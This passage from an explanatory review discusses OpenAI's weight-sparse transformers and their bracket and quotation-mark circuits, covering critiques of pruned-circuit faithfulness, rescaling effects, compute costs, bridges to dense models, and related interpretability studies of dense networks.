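Drori's models were much smaller than OpenAI's and learned from stories instead of code, and none of the tasks involved brackets. Drori also set discarded nodes to zero, where OpenAI used their averages, because zeroing usually gave much smaller circuits. One commenter on the post was surprised by this, having generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but that it would have taken around 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. Given these differences, the experiments show that a low loss and a small, readable circuit do not guarantee faithfulness, but they do not show that the bracket circuit is unfaithful.

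Rescaling is another possible source of error, and this one does apply to OpenAI's models. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains, and a few nodes with little influence in the full model can determine the pruned model's answer. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits became much larger. In one model they also did better on same-gender prompts, but in a smaller model they did worse. OpenAI's models have a similar rescaling step, and the team also adjusts the scale of a pruned model's logits, so some of the same magnification is possible in their circuits.

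Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training. On this view, the solution is a better way to search for circuits, and OpenAI's claim that sparse models have smaller circuits would need to be retested with circuits known to be faithful.

A commenter on Drori's post proposed such a search, which would switch off only some of the discarded nodes, chosen at random or by an optimiser to make the loss as high as possible. Suppose that, in the full model, one discarded node adds 2 to the correct token's score and another subtracts 2. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so pruning can leave out both nodes even though they matter. Switching off only one would change the score and expose the omission. The optimiser would have to choose the same nodes for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting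 noise in individual inputs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial ablations of this kind to split a language model's weights into simpler parts. An earlier version of that method did not use them, so its estimates of which parts matter were not robust to them. Gao and colleagues did not use adversarial ablation to find the bracket circuit, which might need more nodes to withstand it.

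### Is head 125 really uniform?

Drori's finding about attention is directly relevant to the first step of the bracket circuit. In the full model, a head in the pronoun task attended strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit kept none of that head's query or key channels, so the head attended uniformly. The circuit still worked because the value channels it kept were active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so averaging over the whole sentence was enough to pass on the name's gender.

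The published bracket circuit has the same form, with a value channel of head 125 but no query or key channels. If pruning discarded all the query and key channels, mean ablation would make the query-key dot products equal, and the pruned head would compute a plain average whatever it did in the full model. Uniform attention in the pruned circuit would therefore not be evidence of how the original head behaves.

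Gao and colleagues do not say whether they observed head 125's nearly zero query and constant keys before or after pruning. For the quotation-mark circuit, they made the necessary check by fixing the relevant query channel at a constant across the pretraining data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the output. They report no equivalent test for head 125.

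Dilution provides indirect evidence from the full model. Suppose that the head gave each opening bracket w times as much weight as any other token. With b opening brackets among n tokens, and a signal of 1 at each bracket, it would output

bw / (n + b(w − 1))

For w = 1 this is the plain average, b/n. With w = 1,000, the output for two brackets would fall only from 0.996 at ten tokens to 0.953 at a hundred. That does not fit a signal that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the head cannot be attending almost entirely to brackets. With w = 3, however, the output would fall from 0.43 to 0.058, and in long texts it would shrink almost in proportion to 1/n, as the plain average does. The attacks therefore support broad attention but don't show that it is exactly uniform.

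OpenAI has released the model in a form anyone can run, so researchers can settle the question directly. They could record head 125's attention weights on bracket prompts and on ordinary code, and compare each weight with 1/n. They could then force the attention weights to be exactly equal and measure how much the loss rises.

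## What sparse training gains and what it costs

The main evidence that weight-sparse training makes a model easier to interpret is that circuits in weight-sparse models have roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models. Gao and colleagues found about this ratio, averaged across tasks, at every task loss they targeted. The doubts about pruned circuits apply to both the dense and the weight-sparse circuits, because the same kind of search produced them all.

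OpenAI describes the work as a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, will be simpler.

A circuit with one-sixteenth as many edges doesn't necessarily have one-sixteenth as many nodes. It could have a quarter as many nodes in each connected group, or the same number of nodes with one-sixteenth as many connections between them. There are fewer nodes to understand only in the first case.

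Sparsity also reduces capability. In a model of fixed size, lowering L0 shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues improved this trade-off by making the models wider. With the same number of layers and the same L0, a wider model had a lower loss and smaller circuits. It has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible positions for them. The team estimates that specifying those positions takes on the order of L0 · log N bits, where N is the total number of weights, so each doubling of N adds about one bit of freedom per nonzero weight. Training on more data also lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

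### An easier circuit to trace

The string-closing circuit shows the method at its best. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the published diagram shows all of them. The first MLP layer turns the embedding of the opening quotation mark into two signals. One neuron is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

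An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This head attends to one token, whereas head 125 in the bracket circuit averages over all of them.

The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges on its two neurons and two attention channels, so someone tracing it without quotation-mark prompts would have only 32 other edges to rule out. The bracket circuit has 283 edges. Gao and colleagues' third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, has 100 edges on seven channels, and they think both it and the bracket circuit may be difficult to understand without task data. They picked all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so a typical circuit is probably harder to understand.

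### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested interpretability without first choosing a task. They asked whether a short description could cover when a single weight matters in ordinary text.

Their procedure sets one weight to zero and records how much the model's predictions change at every token. A language model then looks at the tokens where the predictions changed most, with eight tokens of context on either side, and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. Each function returns true where the weight is supposed to matter.

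To score a function, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the function is true, then switch it off only where the function is true. A function passes if the first run recovers at least three quarters of the performance lost by removing the weight, and the second at most one quarter. The function must also be true at no more than half of all positions, so it can't pass by covering nearly everything. For one weight in OpenAI's model, a function that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from` recovered all of the lost performance.

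The researchers drew the weights from the MLP layers of four models. They scored each chosen function again on ten new samples of text and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Training | Passed on the original text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | Weight-sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Weight-sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
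| Drori's story model | Dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. About 98 per cent of the weight-sparse model's weights are zero, so the dense model has about 5,000 nonzero weights for every 100 in the sparse one. At the robust rates, roughly 90 of those 100 weights are unexplained, compared with roughly 4,900 of the 5,000.

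Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test, although about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss passed. A description that passes also covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

The test is poorly suited to brackets. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their functions cannot easily express conditions that depend on state across a prompt, and nesting depth depends on such state. Their example is a weight from the quotation-mark circuit that matters inside an open string. The best function that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. In a long list, the opening brackets would be more than eight tokens back. The main steps of the bracket circuit also run through attention heads, which the rates in the table do not cover.

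### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are inefficient at multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros because they get their speed from units called tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, tensor cores can carry out about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

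If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are irregular, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros. The processor can load and multiply the whole block, which wastes nearly all the work, or handle the nonzero weights one by one on its slower units. The team found that handling them one by one was faster when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. Special hardware would not remove the problem, because it would need extra wiring to carry each weight separately to where it is used.

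Training also takes extra computation, because even the weights at zero need an update at every step. The team tried to save computation by discarding most of the optimiser's running averages, but this made the models noticeably worse.

Some of this waste is avoidable. For example, many neurons are dead by the end of training, and the team expects that better methods will revive them. But it does not expect weight-sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, or to reach the capabilities of the leading models. It has also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It aims instead to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which researchers could look for circuit patterns that recur in larger dense models.

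### Bridges to a dense model

That plan depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that they do. Weight-sparse and dense models largely do badly at predicting the same tokens, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models that make similar predictions can have different circuits, so the team also tried to link the internals of the two kinds of model.

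Bridges are trained maps that translate activations between a dense model and a weight-sparse one. Each attention and MLP block has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and its decoder translates back. Training updates the sparse model and the bridges together and leaves the dense model unchanged.

Part of the training rewards accurate translation between the two models. The rest uses hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and trains them to match the dense model's predictions. In a four-layer model, each of the eight blocks could come from either model, which gives 256 combinations, but the researchers trained only on runs that cross once.

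They then tried to change the dense model's behaviour by changing a single channel in the sparse one. In the first experiment, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quotation mark. The team chose a channel that distinguishes double from single quotation marks, measured how its value would differ if the mark were single, and sent that difference across the bridge to the dense model. As they strengthened the change, the dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply.

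The second experiment used a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with a word such as `if` or `while` and end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. Moving the channel towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker.

In both cases, a direction found through the sparse model controlled the dense model's output. This doesn't show that the dense model computes the answer by the same steps. The researchers also chose the channels by hand. Neither experiment involved nested lists, so it is still unknown whether a dense model has a counterpart to channel 1249. Bridges still require the extra compute of sparse training, because each dense model needs its own sparse partner. To reduce that compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training the partner only on a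 narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals.

### Adding sparsity after training

Removing most of the weights from a finished dense model would take less compute than training a sparse one. Zhang (2026) tried this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* on a vision transformer that classifies images, removing 70 or 90 per cent of the weights and then retraining it to recover accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class.

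The circuits had about a third as many weights at 70 per cent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 per cent, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. The number of nodes in the circuits did not fall. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0 per cent of all nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained between 15.6 and 15.9 per cent.

Zhang's result does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who imposed sparsity while the model was learning. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights after the computation is organised. Zhang did not test a vision transformer trained sparse from the start. But the result shows that a circuit can have fewer edges because the model has fewer weights, so the 16-fold figure would be more convincing with a matching comparison of nodes. The string-closing circuit, with 12 nodes, is small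 by both node and edge count.

Zhang also limited the rescaling that lets a few surviving nodes dominate a pruned model. Without this limit, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than the sparsest models' circuits did. This would have made the sparse circuits look smaller than they were. Gao and colleagues don't describe such a limit, so rescaling could explain part of their result.

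Sparsity added after training may still be useful if it comes with new units. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues approximate each dense weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each coordinate between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs, and they use these coordinates as the units when searching for circuits.

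In tests on models of up to 27 billion parameters, they found circuits that were as faithful to the original model as those from trained replacement methods but had fewer edges, and they used less than 1 per cent as much data. This weakens the argument that small circuits require sparse training. But the new coordinates are not the network's own, so Gao and colleagues' objection to learned coordinates also applies to them.

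### Closing brackets in dense models

Two other studies looked at how dense models close brackets. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a model with 67 million parameters that, given the text `< u , v`, predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547. The researchers had split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use. They searched for the pieces involved in this prediction and kept 158.

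Attention carries information about the opening bracket forward to `v` in several steps. In layer 2, part of the query specifically matches opening delimiters, which resembles a lookup more than the averaging in OpenAI's circuit. Later MLP pieces help select the right closing symbol. When the researchers removed the two most influential of these, the model still predicted a closing symbol, but the probability of `>` fell to 0.046 and the prediction moved towards others such as `)`.

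A less demanding search found a set of only 14 pieces that also predicted `>` when all the others were off. This set failed completely when an optimiser chose the most damaging way to leave the discarded pieces partly on.

The dense model's 158 pieces and the 7 nodes in the diagram of the bracket circuit are different units, so the counts don't show that sparse training made the mechanism 20 times simpler. The tasks also differ, since the dense model had to choose a type of bracket instead of a depth. And the 158 pieces come from a stricter search than OpenAI's, which is closer to the one that found 14. An advantage the sparse circuit does have is that its description gives the calculation, an average followed by a threshold, while the graph of 158 pieces shows how strongly each piece influences the next but not what function connects them.

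In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why dense models get parentheses wrong. They gave seven models (124 million to 7 billion parameters) lines of code that needed one to four closing parentheses, and measured which answer each attention head and neuron favoured. Most of the useful components were accurate for only one of the four cases and added noise in the others. But one head in CodeLlama-7b was almost always right in all four, while the full model averaged 96 per cent accuracy.

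Rai and colleagues conclude that errors occur when unreliable mechanisms outweigh sound ones. When they amplified the more reliable components, some models' accuracy rose from 0 to around 100 per cent. Dense training can therefore produce a compact, correct mechanism for brackets. But finding that mechanism is not enough to predict the model's answer, because other components may outweigh it. In the weight-sparse model, one circuit was enough to predict two kinds of error. Sparse training may leave fewer competing mechanisms, but Rai and colleagues did not examine weight-sparse models. Their method also considers only components that affect the final scores directly, so it would not count head 125, whose average reaches the output through head 80.

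### Readable neurons and readable connections

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire question whether dense networks are as tangled as supporters of sparse training assume. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single function.

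Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. A second model, given a short description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

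If these findings hold generally, there is less reason to use sparse training just to get understandable neurons. The findings are compatible with the 0.4 per cent that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured in Pythia-70m, a much smaller and older model, because that figure describes individual weights. A neuron can have a clear role even if thousands of small connections determine when it fires.

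Connections between components can mislead even when the components themselves are clear. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer dense model whose internal activity the researchers had already translated into more interpretable features. They calculated the direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token `IN` to an output raised the score of `utions`, which never follows `IN` in the training data. Other parts of the model normally outweigh this connection, so it has little effect, even though anyone reading the weights would see it first.

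Removing the least effective 70 per cent of these connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the helpful ones that remained still outnumbered the original model's parameters. Weight-sparse training directly limits the number of connections, while readable neurons alone do not.
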